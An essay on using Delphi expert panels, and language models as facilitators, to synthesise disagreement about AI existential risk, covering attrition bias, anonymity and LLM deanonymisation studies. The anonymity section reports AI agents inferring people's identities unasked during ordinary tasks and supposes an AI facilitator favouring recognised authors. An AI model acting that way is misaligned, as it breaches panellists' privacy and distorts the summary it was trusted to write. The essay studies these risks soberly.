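# Lessons from Delphi panels for using AI to synthesise expert disagreement on AI risk

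## How a Delphi study works, and the dispute about AI risk

The Delphi method is a procedure for collecting and refining the opinions of a group of experts. A facilitator sends the same questions to every member of a panel. The panellists answer separately and anonymously, usually with a number and a written rationale. The facilitator then sends everyone a summary of the numbers and rationales and invites them to revise their answers. After two to four such rounds, the facilitator reports the group's final answer and how far the panellists still differ. Researchers have used the method since the 1950s on questions with little data, first in military planning and later in technology forecasting, business and, most of all, medicine.

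Language models can now do much of the facilitator's work, and they can also imitate panellists. Whether either use is wise depends on which parts of the procedure produce its benefits, and seventy years of Delphi studies provide some evidence about this. The dispute over whether AI will cause a catastrophe for humanity is a hard test case because the experts disagree so much at the outset.

### Origins at RAND

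The RAND Corporation, a Californian think tank that advised the US Air Force, developed the Delphi method to address a question that nobody could settle by experiment. heise online reports in *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* that the mathematician Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and after further rounds the range was 167 to 360. The highest answer had been a hundred times the lowest and was now roughly twice it, though nobody could check whether the right number lay inside the narrower range.

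heise online dates the RAND report to November 1951, while Dalkey later gave 1953 as the year in which the two men introduced repeated rounds with feedback. RAND kept the work secret for about a decade. When Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, published an account of it, they gave the aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". RAND had an easier testing ground too. Gordon, in *The Delphi Method*, a later guide to the technique, recalls a project that pooled the forecasts of horse-racing handicappers, which the researchers could check within 24 hours.

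In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) names three defining features of the procedure and ties each to a fault of ordinary meetings. Anonymous response, by questionnaire, limits the influence of dominant individuals; Dalkey notes that how much people talk has very little to do with how much they know. Iteration with controlled feedback means that panellists answer more than once and see only the facilitator's summary between rounds. This reduces "noise", the discussion that serves personal and group interests rather than the problem. Statistical group response means that the facilitator calculates the group's answer from everyone's final answers, so no panellist has to give way to produce a group answer. In *Delphi*, Dalkey (1967) called a remaining spread of opinion on the last round "the normal outcome".

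Panellists do not need to agree, because the group's answer is calculated. But seeing the group's figure and then being asked to think again gives them a reason to move towards it. Dalkey ran experiments with students in 1968, partly to learn whether such movement improves the answer.

### One study from recruitment to report

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), a forecast of the next fifty years, made the Delphi method widely known. Gordon and Helmer set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. They approached about 150 people, and of the 82 who answered at least one questionnaire, 42 were RAND staff or consultants. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart and returned an average of 14.5 per round. Panels of about this size are still normal. Gordon's guide puts most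 at 15 to 35 people, and advises facilitators to expect between 35 and 75 per cent of those they invite to accept.

Gordon and Helmer first asked the science panel to name inventions and breakthroughs that were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years, and condensed the replies into 49 items. In the second round, each panellist estimated the probability that each item would arrive in each of several periods. The facilitators used these estimates to calculate the year by which each panellist gave the item an even chance of having happened.

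They then sorted the panellists' years from earliest to latest. The median is the middle year. The lower quartile marks off the earliest quarter of the years, and the upper quartile marks off the latest quarter. The gap between the two quartiles, called the interquartile range, is the usual measure of spread in a Delphi study. The results for three of the 49 items are below, with the median first and the quartiles in brackets.

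| Item | Second round | Third round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable weather forecasts | 1975 (1972–1988) | announced as agreed | |
| Chemical control of heredity | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Personality-changing drugs | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

Gordon and Helmer judged that the panel already agreed well enough on ten items, including weather forecasting. They announced the agreed view and asked anyone who strongly disagreed to explain why. From the other 39 items they picked 17 at their own discretion and put them to the panel again, asking people whose dates fell outside the majority's range to give reasons. The fourth questionnaire set out the majority view beside the minority's reasons. On the drugs, for instance, the minority expected a wait of fifty years or more, because research had barely begun and hostile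 public reaction would cause delays. The published report charted the final median and quartiles for each remaining item as a bar.

Across the questions that four of the panels answered more than once, the interquartile range typically fell to about five-eighths of its initial width. A fall in the spread of answers from one round to the next is called convergence, whatever its cause. The cause here is hard to identify because the panels' membership changed between rounds and the facilitators reworded items they thought ambiguous. For example, "chemical control of heredity" became control of hereditary *defects*, and later only the feasibility of controlling *some* of them. Gordon and Helmer only conjectured that sharper wording had helped to narrow the ranges. They also regretted not having pressed the minority harder for its reasons.

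Looking back, Gordon counts oral contraceptives, organ transplants and automated translation among the accurate forecasts, and controlled thermonuclear power and a manned landing on Mars among the big misses. The tally is loose, with no scoring rule, and is little evidence of whether the extra rounds helped.

### Consensus studies and forecasting studies

Most Delphi studies today do not make forecasts. In medicine, the typical panel rates proposed definitions, symptoms or recommendations, and the facilitator keeps those that pass a threshold, such as 80 per cent of ratings within one point of the median. Consensus in the strict sense means agreement by a stated criterion of this kind. *Finding consensus on frailty assessment in acute care through Delphi method* describes the usual arrangement, in which rounds continue until the panel meets a criterion that the researchers set in advance.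 On this account, the method is useful where evidence is missing or contradictory.

For some of these tasks, the goal is agreement itself. Gordon cites a study in which 28 back-pain researchers from 12 countries agreed on standard definitions of low back pain so that surveys in different places would give comparable figures. But agreement does not make a forecast correct, and nine experts who all say 1 per cent may all be wrong. This distinction is easy to overlook because people often treat expert consensus as a kind of "evidence", as *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method* (2023) notes.

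In the textbook account of a forecasting Delphi in OTexts' *The Delphi method*, the facilitator combines the final forecasts once their spread has fallen to a satisfactory level, usually giving each expert equal weight. This stopping rule does not easily suit a question on which the experts may have good reasons to keep disagreeing. Murray Turoff's policy Delphi drops the aim of agreement in order to draw out opposing positions.

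### The dispute about AI risk

The dispute is over how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning one that kills nearly all of humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The concerned group, which includes many researchers who work on making AI systems behave as intended, gives probabilities of ten per cent or more. The sceptical group, which includes many superforecasters (generalists with a proven record in forecasting tournaments), gives a fraction of one per cent. The two sides' estimates can differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and months of discussion have barely changed them. The sceptics do not usually deny that AI is advancing fast, and the concerned group does not usually think disaster is certain.

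A gap of that size can have several causes, which call for different remedies. One cause is that people interpret the question differently, as happened when the 1964 automation panel was asked about machine intelligence. With the original wording, the upper quartile of the answers was "never". Gordon and Helmer then asked about a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150, and the quartiles were 1985 and 2025. When they added that "comprehend" meant only the ability to respond to printed questions, the quartiles narrowed to 1984 and 2000. In the AI-risk dispute, "catastrophe" and "caused by AI" are at least as open to interpretation. One panellist may count a war in which AI played some part, while another may count only a deliberate takeover by machines.

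People may also have different evidence. Some experts on the 1964 weapons panel knew military secrets that they could not share with the others, so feedback could not have removed the difference. Employees of AI companies who have worked with unreleased models are in much the same position on a public panel. Where the evidence is public, a facilitator can circulate it.

Experts who share definitions and evidence can still differ in their models of the world, meaning their views of what causes what. The population panel agreed fairly well about when birth control would be available but much less about how far people would accept it, and the forecasts of world population depended on acceptance. For AI, the corresponding questions are whether very capable systems will pursue aims that their makers did not intend, and whether people will notice and correct this in time. Dalkey thought Delphi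 was one of the most efficient ways to uncover such implicit models. Changing a model is harder than uncovering it, though, because each side uses its existing model to interpret new facts.

Values are the remaining source of disagreement. In his guide, Gordon separates questions about whether something will happen from questions about whether it ought to, and warns that the second kind may need different experts. Two people who agree on a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe may disagree about whether to accept that risk. In principle this should not affect their probability estimates, but a panellist who hopes that a high published figure will prompt precautions has a motive to give a higher estimate than they believe. One of the 1964 panellists raised a version of this worry.

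Gordon and Helmer conceded the temptation but denied that such a forecast must defeat itself. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability of the event, in per cent, once the public has heard a forecast of *x* per cent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that *f*(*x*) = 12 − 0.2*x*. A forecast of zero then makes people complacent, and the true risk is 12 per cent, while a forecast of 40 leads to precautions that reduce the risk to 4. A forecast of 10 leaves the risk at 10, so a panellist can honestly give it.

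### Three jobs for AI

The idea of automating part of a Delphi study is nearly as old as the method. In *Delphi Process*, Brown (1968) expected that each expert would soon have a console linked to a computer, which would work out the group's response and send it back. In *The Delphi Method*, Linstone and Turoff (1975) described a "real-time Delphi" in which a program largely replaced the team that compiles the results. This removed the delay between rounds, but the designers had to fix the form of the communication beforehand, whereas a human team could adapt it as answers came in. Such programs could count and sort answers but could not read the reasons experts gave for them.

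Language models can do three jobs in a Delphi study. A model can write the summary that panellists see between rounds, in effect determining which reasons reach the group and how they are worded. It can also mediate between experts, for example by asking two of them what would change their minds, passing an objection from one to the other, or drafting a statement of their disagreement that both accept. Both jobs are forms of AI-facilitated synthesis, and in both the opinions still come from people. In the third job, the model replaces the panellists, answering as an economist or a safety researcher might. The median of these answers describes the model's output, and separate evidence is needed to show how it relates to what experts think.

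### An example panel

A small invented panel makes it easier to see what any of these changes would do to the result. Nine panellists give the following probabilities, in per cent, that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 10, 20, 25, 40

The median is the fifth figure, 1 per cent. The mean, the sum divided by nine, is about 10.8 per cent. A newspaper could print either as a correct summary of the nine answers. They differ because the mean depends on the size of every answer, while the median depends only on the middle one. If the most worried panellist raised their answer from 40 to 90 per cent, the mean would rise to about 16.3 per cent and the median would stay at 1 per cent.

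Dalkey gives two modest guarantees. The median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers, and the error of the mean is never greater than the average individual error. Dalkey calls the first guarantee a very weak statement, and the example supports this, since both guarantees hold even though the median and mean differ more than tenfold. The median is also not a typical opinion on this panel, because four people put the risk at half the median or less and four put it at ten times the median or more.

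Now suppose that the panellist at 1 per cent declines the invitation, and the facilitator recruits someone who says 10.

| Summary of the nine answers, in per cent | Original panel | After the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | 10 |
| Mean | 10.8 | 11.8 |
| Geometric mean | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Quartiles (third and seventh answers) | 0.2 and 20 | 0.2 and 20 |

Only one of the nine panellists has changed their answer, but the median, which Delphi studies report most often, rises tenfold. The mean hardly changes, and the quartiles do not change at all. The geometric mean, which is the ninth root of the nine answers multiplied together, averages ratios instead of differences, and it also hardly changes.

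## Who joins the panel and who drops out

In the invented panel, one refusal and one replacement moved the median from 1 to 10 per cent before anyone had read a rationale. Real facilitators get far more refusals. *Working towards consensus on methods used to elicit participant-reported safety data*, a Delphi study on how malaria drug trials should ask patients about side effects, invited 72 researchers. Twenty-five completed the first round, 16 responded to the second and 10 to the third, so the final agreement came from 14 per cent of those invited.

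### Selection before the first round

Facilitators rarely choose a Delphi panel at random. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed 287 studies and found that in 78 per cent, researchers sought out people with particular characteristics, such as a professional role. In 29 per cent, people already recruited suggested others, a method called snowball sampling. Since people tend to suggest colleagues whose judgement they trust, a panel recruited this way can end up sharing the outlook of its first few members.

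*Use of Delphi in health sciences research* notes that strict criteria for who counts as an expert produce more homogeneous panels. On AI risk, such criteria can determine much of the result in advance. A facilitator who requires publications on AI risk will recruit people who thought the subject worth years of work, while one who requires a forecasting record will recruit generalists, many of them sceptical.

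Even if a facilitator invites both camps equally, one may accept more often than the other. Suppose the facilitator invites 50 concerned experts, who would all put the risk at 20 per cent, and 50 sceptics, who would all put it at 0.5 per cent. Suppose also that 30 per cent of the concerned experts accept but only 10 per cent of the sceptics do, because many sceptics think a long survey about AI catastrophe is a waste of time. The panel then has 15 concerned members and 5 sceptics, and its median is 20 per cent. If the acceptance rates were reversed, the median would be 0.5 per cent. Overall acceptance is 20 per cent in both cases, so readers could not tell from that figure which camp was over-represented. An overall rate of 20 per cent is realistic. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) received completed surveys from 20 per cent of the 826 invitees they could track for *Prioritization of Risks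 from Artificial Intelligence*.

A facilitator can reduce this uncertainty by noting each invitee's public position beforehand and reporting the acceptance rate for each camp. Schifano and Niederberger advise at least ten people in each expert group, and say this may mean inviting five to ten times as many.

### How many people leave

Most people who join a Delphi study finish it. In Schifano and Niederberger's review, the median panel had 31 members in the first round and 26 in the last. Among panels that did not grow, the last round had on average 19 per cent fewer members than the first. Some facilitators added people between rounds, so people may have left even when the headcount stayed the same.

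Gargon, Crew and colleagues (2019), in *Higher number of items associated with significantly lower response rates*, examined 31 studies that used Delphi rounds to agree on what clinical trials should measure. Typically, at least 80 per cent of the people invited to the second round of voting took part, though the rate ranged from 45 to 100 per cent. Individual groups within a study could have much lower rates, such as 24 per cent in one group of patients and public representatives. Facilitators often invite only those who answered the previous round, so losses compound. A panel that keeps 80 per cent of its members from each round to the next has 64 per cent left in the third round and about half in the fourth.

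### Whether dissenters leave more often

Dropout can bias a Delphi panel's result if dissenters are more likely to leave, whereas random dropout only makes the result less precise. In *Participants' Response to the Delphi Method* (1984), Bardecki reported that panellists with extreme views were more likely to drop out than those with moderate ones. Some of the agreement in a final round could therefore come from the absence of people who disagreed.

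Later authors have repeated the idea more often than they have tested it. The 2011 review *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure* warned only that people with minority opinions "may be more likely to drop out", and Gargon and colleagues are similarly cautious. But Belton, Wright and colleagues, in *Delphi with feedback of rationales*, state as fact that this happens in studies with high attrition, citing a commentary.

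One experiment is consistent with the worry that dissenters drop out, but doesn't confirm it. In *The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features*, Meijering and Tobi (2016) gave some experts the panel's rationales with a statistical summary, and gave others only the rationales. More experts dropped out of the group that saw the statistics. Perhaps dissenters left because they saw how isolated they were, but this group also had more to read, and we can't tell from the drop-out rate whether those who left were dissenters. Among experts who saw only rationales, agreement fell in one part of the questionnaire. This may be partly because more dissenters stayed, but new arguments could also have reduced agreement.

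The best evidence against a large bias is an experiment by Boel, Navarro-Compán and colleagues (2021), reported in *Two different invitation approaches for consecutive rounds of a Delphi survey*. They invited one group to every round, whether or not its members had answered the previous one, and invited members of the other group back only if they had. The response rate was 61 per cent in the first group and 46 per cent in the second, yet the final outcomes were comparable, so the extra losses did little harm in that study. Both groups still lost many people, however, and if the same kind of person dropped out of both, the two results would have shifted in the same direction.

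Panellists who drop out mostly give mundane reasons. Of the nine who missed the second round of *Beyond the canvas*, a study on recognising artistic talent, five cited lack of time, three personal reasons and one lack of interest. Time conflicts were also the main reason in *Understanding occupational safety and health surveillance*. These answers do not rule out a link between dissent and drop-out, since people find time for exercises they think worthwhile, and those who think a study is misguided may say they are too busy out of politeness. Such a link is plausible, but the evidence is too thin to say how strong it usually is.

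### A shift without a change of mind

The nine-person panel shows how much a modest loss of panellists can change the results. Its first-round answers were 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 10, 20, 25 and 40 per cent. Suppose the panellists who answered 25 and 40 leave and the other seven repeat their answers. That is a loss of 22 per cent, close to the average in health studies.

| Summary, in per cent | All nine | Without 25 and 40 | Without the two at 0.1 |
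|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Mean | 10.8 | 4.6 | 13.8 |
| Highest minus lowest | 39.9 | 19.9 | 39.8 |
| Interquartile range | 19.8 | 5.4 | 21.8 |

The range and the median both halve. The interquartile range shrinks to just over a quarter of its original width, a sharper narrowing than the 1964 panels typically achieved over all their rounds. A facilitator who compared only the two sets of figures would report strong convergence towards a lower risk.

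In the last column, by contrast, the median rises tenfold when the two most sceptical panellists leave, but the spread barely changes. A facilitator who checks for attrition bias only when a panel converges would miss this shift.

### How to check for attrition bias

The most direct check is to compare the first-round answers of leavers and stayers. In the example, the leavers' median was 32.5 per cent and the stayers' was 0.5 per cent. *STrengthening the Reporting Of Pharmacogenetic Studies*, a project to improve reports of research on genes and drug response, used a version of this check. For each professional group, the researchers plotted participants' average first-round scores, grouped by whether they had completed the second round. An average over many items can hide a dissenter who scored some unusually high and others unusually low, so for a single probability it is better to plot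 the answers themselves.

Comparing people's backgrounds is a weaker substitute, because two radiologists with identical careers can disagree about when to use a contrast agent. In *Delphi consensus of specialist radiologists on imaging criteria for gadolinium contrast use*, 14 of 21 radiologists continued to the second round. The researchers found no consistent difference between leavers and stayers in seniority, specialty, experience or region, and concluded that the loss had probably not changed the panel's composition much. They could not check later losses because they had stopped linking answers to individuals. A code number for each panellist would have kept the link without showing anyone's name to the panel.

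Small panels limit every such comparison. Four of the nine invented panellists put the risk at 10 per cent or more. If two panellists left for reasons unrelated to their views, there would be a one in six chance that both came from those four. Losing two people from the same side is therefore weak evidence about why they left, but it distorts the median whatever the reason.

For that reason, facilitators should report the full panel and the completers separately. Any change in a summary figure splits into two parts:

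last round (stayers) − first round (everyone) = [first round (stayers) − first round (everyone)] + [last round (stayers) − first round (stayers)]

The first bracket is the effect of attrition, and the second is the effect of people revising their answers. For the median in the example, the brackets are −0.5 and 0, so attrition explains the whole change. A facilitator already has all the figures needed for this calculation.

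If the two people who left had stayed and given any answers from 0 to 100 per cent, the final median would have been between 0.2 and 1 per cent, and the mean between 3.5 and 25.8 per cent. These ranges are wide, but they require no assumption about why the two left. *Development of a checklist of standard items for processing individual participant data*, a protocol for a medical Delphi study, describes plans to invite everyone to the second round, compare the answers of those who withdraw with everyone else's, and repeat the analysis using only people who answered both rounds.

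### Workload as a cause

Gargon and colleagues found that response rates were about 1.4 percentage points lower for every ten additional questionnaire items, and about four points lower for every fifty additional panellists. The studies they compared also differed in other ways, so shortening a questionnaire might not have the same effect.

A heavy workload can also make people with one opinion drop out more than people with another. Quirk's, a trade magazine for market researchers, describes experiments with a survey about an interactive television service. People with little interest in the service were far more likely to abandon the long version than the short one, so the long version overstated public interest. A long questionnaire on AI catastrophe might lose sceptics in the same way, which would make the final median too high.

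Reading other people's rationales adds to the load. With 30 panellists, ten questions and 150 words per rationale, each person has 29 × 10 × 150 = 43,500 words to read between rounds, which takes about three hours. Belton and colleagues tested how much of this people can take in. They recruited 252 people online and gave each one ten yes-or-no forecasting questions on current affairs, such as whether China and the United States would resume trade talks. After answering, each participant saw answers and rationales collected earlier from 6, 9, 12, 15 or 18 other people, and could then revise. In every condition, two thirds of the answers shown contradicted the participant's own. In half the conditions, everyone on the same side gave the same argument in different words, and in the other half each side had three arguments.

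Participants rated the workload as moderate, with a median of 53 out of 100, and the rating did not rise significantly with group size. When each side had a single argument, participants spent longer reading in larger groups. But when each side had three, the average reading time peaked at 58 minutes in groups of 13 and fell to 47 minutes in groups of 19, although there was more to read. Belton and colleagues infer that people had begun to process the material more simply. Interest and enjoyment also peaked in groups of 13.

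The experiment found no overload in groups of up to 19, but even the most varied set of 18 rationales contained only six distinct arguments. Participants also finished in one sitting, and the experiment did not measure drop-out between rounds. A panel on AI risk has more arguments, and longer ones, and its members are busy specialists, so they may start skimming much sooner. A facilitator would not easily notice, since someone who skims still returns a completed form.

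### What AI could change

Language models could reduce panellists' work at several points. Saeri and colleagues placed AI-generated summaries above the experts' own comments and filled in each person's earlier answers in advance, so panellists only had to edit the answers they wanted to change. Seventy-nine per cent finished all three rounds, about the same as the average in health studies. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell what the rate would have been without these measures.

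Pre-filled answers also make a completed form harder to interpret. A panellist who reads the opposing case and rejects it leaves the same record as one who just clicks through to the end. Schifano and Niederberger discuss such clicking through as satisficing, or doing just enough to produce an acceptable answer. Some panellists may also side with the majority to end the study. If the lower effort keeps a dissenter on the panel who then sides with the majority, fewer people drop out, but the final agreement is less trustworthy than if the dissenter had left.

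Panels can also use a real-time Delphi, which lets people contribute continuously and suits those who cannot keep to a timetable of rounds. Evaluations cited by Schifano and Niederberger found no significant difference in overall results between real-time and conventional studies. One suggested that real-time panellists revise their answers less often but move more towards the group mean when they do.

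An AI-led interview might keep panellists more engaged. A panellist could talk for ten minutes while a model asked follow-up questions, such as what evidence would halve their estimate, and then drafted a rationale for them to correct. This would take less writing than a written form and might draw out reasons that the form would miss. But it could also put off some groups more than others. Some of those most worried about AI may refuse to confide in an AI company's product, and some sceptics may doubt that it can follow their argument. A facilitator would be wise to offer a human interviewer or a written form as well.

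To test whether an interview keeps dissenters on the panel, a facilitator could randomly assign members of each camp to the interview or the usual form and compare completion within each camp. A rise in overall completion from 80 to 90 per cent would not be enough evidence, because all the gain could come from people near the median. The facilitator should also check whether the people who stayed had engaged with the opposing case, for instance by asking them to state its best argument and say why they rejected it.

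### Why a model should not fill the gap

Using a model to estimate what panellists who left would have said can hide the effect of their departure. The model could read each person's first-round rationale and the later discussion, then produce a second-round answer. Suppose it sees that the remaining panellists are mostly sceptical and guesses 5 per cent for each of the two who left. The panel then appears to have nine answers in both rounds, with a median of 1 per cent each time, but the highest answer has dropped from 40 to 20 per cent. To a reader, the discussion appears to have persuaded the two most worried experts, when in fact they had left and nobody had changed their mind.

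Statisticians usually fill in missing answers by assuming that people with the same recorded characteristics and earlier answers would have given similar later answers whether or not they left. Someone who leaves because they think the discussion has gone the wrong way breaks that assumption, and this can't be detected from the answers of those who stayed. Filling in a single best guess also hides how uncertain it is. Even a model that imitates experts well on average would have no information about a worrying test result that a particular panellist had seen the week before. Any such guesses belong in a separate calculation beside the results from panellists who finished, with the number of real answers stated for each round.

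## Anonymity among experts who know each other

A panellist who stays to the last round still has to decide how frank to be. An employee of an AI company may leave a worrying test result out of a rationale if colleagues could work out who wrote it. Someone at a charity that campaigns on AI risk may not want to write that the danger is small. Delphi studies promise anonymity to relieve such pressures, but the promise is hard to keep in a field where people know each other's views, and language models have made it harder.

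### What anonymity is for

In open meetings, a few people can dominate the discussion, and junior people tend to defer to senior ones. Someone who has defended a figure aloud may also stick to it to avoid embarrassment, even after hearing a good argument against it. With an anonymous questionnaire, nobody else on the panel can see who holds a view or who has abandoned one.

Under full anonymity, nobody, including the facilitator, could connect an answer with its author. Few Delphi studies go that far. According to Gordon's guide, no panellist in the early RAND work knew who else was taking part, but the facilitators who sent out the questionnaires did. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, asks only that the facilitator not attribute opinions to individuals when reporting them to the group. This is the usual arrangement, since facilitators need names to send reminders and to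 compare panellists who drop out with those who stay.

The AI-risk study by Saeri and colleagues was anonymous in this limited sense. Its survey showed panellists their own earlier answers, so it must have linked each answer to a person or a code. The published report names most of the 272 panellists, as co-authors or in the acknowledgements, but the supplement quotes their comments without names.

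### Experiments with and without names

Dalkey ran two experiments in 1968 that compared anonymous questionnaires with discussion. In one, ten graduate students working at RAND for the summer formed two groups of five and answered twenty factual questions. Each group answered half the questions through discussion, following a set procedure, and half through four rounds of questionnaires in separate cubicles. The questionnaire median was closer to the truth than the discussion consensus on 13 questions and further from it on 7. If the two methods were equally likely to be closer on each question, a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time.

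In the other study, 23 people answered twenty questions alone, then again after seeing the group's median and quartiles, and once more after talking in groups of two or three. The anonymous feedback made the group's median more accurate on 8 questions and less accurate on 4. The discussion then made the median more accurate on 9 and less accurate on 8.

Dalkey also cites a study by Campbell in which Delphi groups forecast 13 of 16 economic indices more accurately, and 2 less accurately, than groups left to work as they liked. But *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), a critique that RAND itself published, cites a study of software staffing in which a Delphi panel did much worse than groups that met in person.

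None of these experiments isolates the effect of anonymity, because the questionnaire groups also wrote instead of speaking, saw medians and did not have to agree. Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other*. At a 2022 conference on uncertainty in AI, they randomly assigned papers and reviewers to online discussions in which reviewers either could or could not see each other's names. Each condition had 289 reviewers and over 300 papers.

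| Measure | Names hidden | Names shown |
|---|---|---|
| Decision closest to a senior reviewer's first score | 40% | 50% |
| Decision closest to a junior reviewer's first score | 29% | 25% |
| Posts per paper, senior reviewers | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Posts per paper, junior reviewers | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Politeness of posts, out of 5 | 3.73 | 3.71 |
| "I felt comfortable expressing my own opinion", out of 5 | 3.85 | 4.10 |
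| Others put in effort, out of 5 | 3.37 | 3.17 |

Senior reviewers had more influence when others could see who they were. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 25, which is modest evidence because the trial asked seven questions. The trial also can't show which decisions were better, since senior reviewers may deserve more weight. Junior reviewers posted equally often whether or not names were visible, so the trial doesn't support the common worry that visible names silence junior people. The differences in the last three rows could easily be due to chance.

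The senior academics who oversaw each discussion knew the reviewers' names in both conditions, just as a Delphi facilitator usually does. The trial therefore supports the usual, partial anonymity. In an accompanying survey, 12 of 167 respondents said they had encountered dishonest behaviour made possible by visible names, mostly at other conferences. Some described authors learning reviewers' names, and reviewers being pressured to review a paper a certain way.

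Journals have tested hiding authors' names from reviewers. *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* (1990) reports a trial with 127 medical manuscripts, in which reviewers who did not see the names wrote slightly better reviews, scoring 3.5 out of 5 compared with 3.1 for those who did. The British Ecological Society's *Double-Anonymous Peer Review Reduces Reviewer Bias, Finds Three-Year Trial* reports that reviewers for the journal *Functional Ecology* were less biased when names were hidden.

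### What anonymity costs

Sackman's main objection was that nobody answers for an anonymous forecast. The facilitator can say that the forecast is the experts' opinion, each expert can blame the others, and the client had no part in it. Dalkey had listed this shared responsibility as an advantage because it frees panellists from their inhibitions, but Sackman thought it encouraged snap answers. As a panellist in a Delphi study for Bell Canada, he answered 207 questions in 65 minutes, about 19 seconds each, and told the director that such judgements deserved no confidence.

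That example is better evidence against long questionnaires than against anonymity. The director knew who Sackman was, and according to the instructions, the form should have taken no more than an hour. Sackman did not compare named and anonymous panels, and in the conference trial, reviewers rated each other's effort no lower when names were hidden. Peter OBrien recounts in a later review of Delphi research that Helmer, defending Delphi, called the critique a "singularly vituperative attack" and that a journal gave a whole issue to responses in 1975.

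A facilitator who knows the panellists' names can restore some accountability without identifying them to each other. The facilitator can send back a rationale that does not support the expert's estimate, or score each expert on questions that will be answered within a year.

Hidden interests are a more serious problem. Sackman observed that experts often forecast the future of their own field and want it to look important. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some of their panellists may work for organisations with a stake in AI, and say that collecting answers anonymously and reporting them only in aggregate limits the effect. This is reasonable protection against one person with an unusual motive, but if a third of the panel shares an interest, the aggregate will reflect it. Publishing separate results for company employees, academics and campaigners would let readers look for this bias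 without learning anyone's name.

Anonymity also prevents panellists from weighing a claim by its author's expertise. The claim "Current models lose track of long tasks" deserves more attention when it comes from someone who tests models every day. Dalkey had people rate their own competence on each question, and found that the combined ratings helped predict how accurate the group's answer would be. But the participants were students answering almanac questions. On AI risk, two people who each claim high competence may mean different things, because the two camps disagree about which expertise matters. One side may point to its knowledge of how models work and the other to its forecasting record.

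Sackman's remaining complaint was that Delphi "systematically inhibits the adversary process". Arguments are filtered before they reach the panel, and often only people with unusual answers have to defend them. But anonymous people can question each other directly, as the conference reviewers did. The real drawback of anonymity is that experts cannot answer some questions without revealing who they are, such as where they saw a particular test result.

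### Recognising colleagues on AI risk

Removing names does not always hide authors from people in the same field. In the 1990 trial, which was in general medicine, blinding succeeded for only 73 per cent of reviewers. Far fewer people work on catastrophic AI risk, and many of them have published both an estimate and the argument behind it. In the invented panel, only one person answered 40 per cent. If colleagues know one invitee who gives that figure in public, they may recognise that person from the number and a familiar argument beside it.

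An expert who has published an estimate is publicly committed to it before the study begins. Anonymity should let them move from 20 per cent to 5 per cent without announcing a change of mind, but only if they trust that they won't be identified. Their employer may give them another reason to fear recognition. A high figure from an AI company's employee could strengthen the case for regulating the company, and a low figure from someone at a safety charity could trouble its donors. A panellist who fears recognition may repeat their public number, and the facilitator would then record a stable opinion even though the panellist had changed their mind.

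### How AI exposes authors and disguises them

Language models can now also recognise some anonymous authors from what they write. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested models on 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authorship had ever been public. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, named the right reviewer for 55 per cent of the reviews. The figure was 76 per cent for reviews by people whose names it rated as very familiar and zero for reviews by people it rated as unknown.

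If a model can recognise people from their writing, the best-known participants on an AI-risk panel would be the most exposed, and they are also the most likely to have a public position to defend. Less prominent people may be exposed too. In *claude knows who you are*, a post on a forum where people often debate AI risk, the software developer Stevens reports being recognised despite being "one of the most minor Internet personalities". The journalist Kelsey Piper, in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, found that a model could identify her from 125 unpublished words. It could not identify friends who had published little, but it sometimes named other members of their social circle. On a Delphi panel, such a wrong guess might get a colleague blamed for a remark they never made.

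An AI facilitator might work out who the panellists are. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents sometimes inferred people's identities during ordinary tasks, without being asked to. A model that recognises a famous researcher's rationale might give it more space in the summary, which would bring back the deference to rank that anonymity is meant to prevent. To check for this, the panel's organisers could give the model the same argument in a well-known author's style and in a neutral one, and compare the summaries.

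Language models can also disguise an author. When Desai and colleagues had a model rewrite private reviews to hide the writer's style, the share that two other tests could attribute correctly fell from about 41 per cent to about 15 per cent. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) also reports that guided rewriting makes news writers harder to identify while preserving the meaning. If the rates for private reviews carried over to a panel of 30 with one rationale each, a model could name about 12 authors before rewriting and 4 or 5 afterwards. The real figures could differ considerably, because those reviews came from only six people.

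Rewriting responses protects anonymity least when their content is distinctive. A researcher known for one argument remains recognisable however it is worded, and removing the argument would defeat the purpose of asking. Heavier rewriting also risks changing what the expert meant, so panellists should approve the rewrites of their own responses before others see them.

### Who holds the transcripts

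An AI-led interview produces a much fuller record than a questionnaire. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that its AI had conducted about how people use AI at work, after removing some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned published work, and linked six of them to specific publications. In several cases the AI's follow-up questions had drawn out details that together made the project recognisable. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, later tried to identify 33 scientists and succeeded with an estimated nine.

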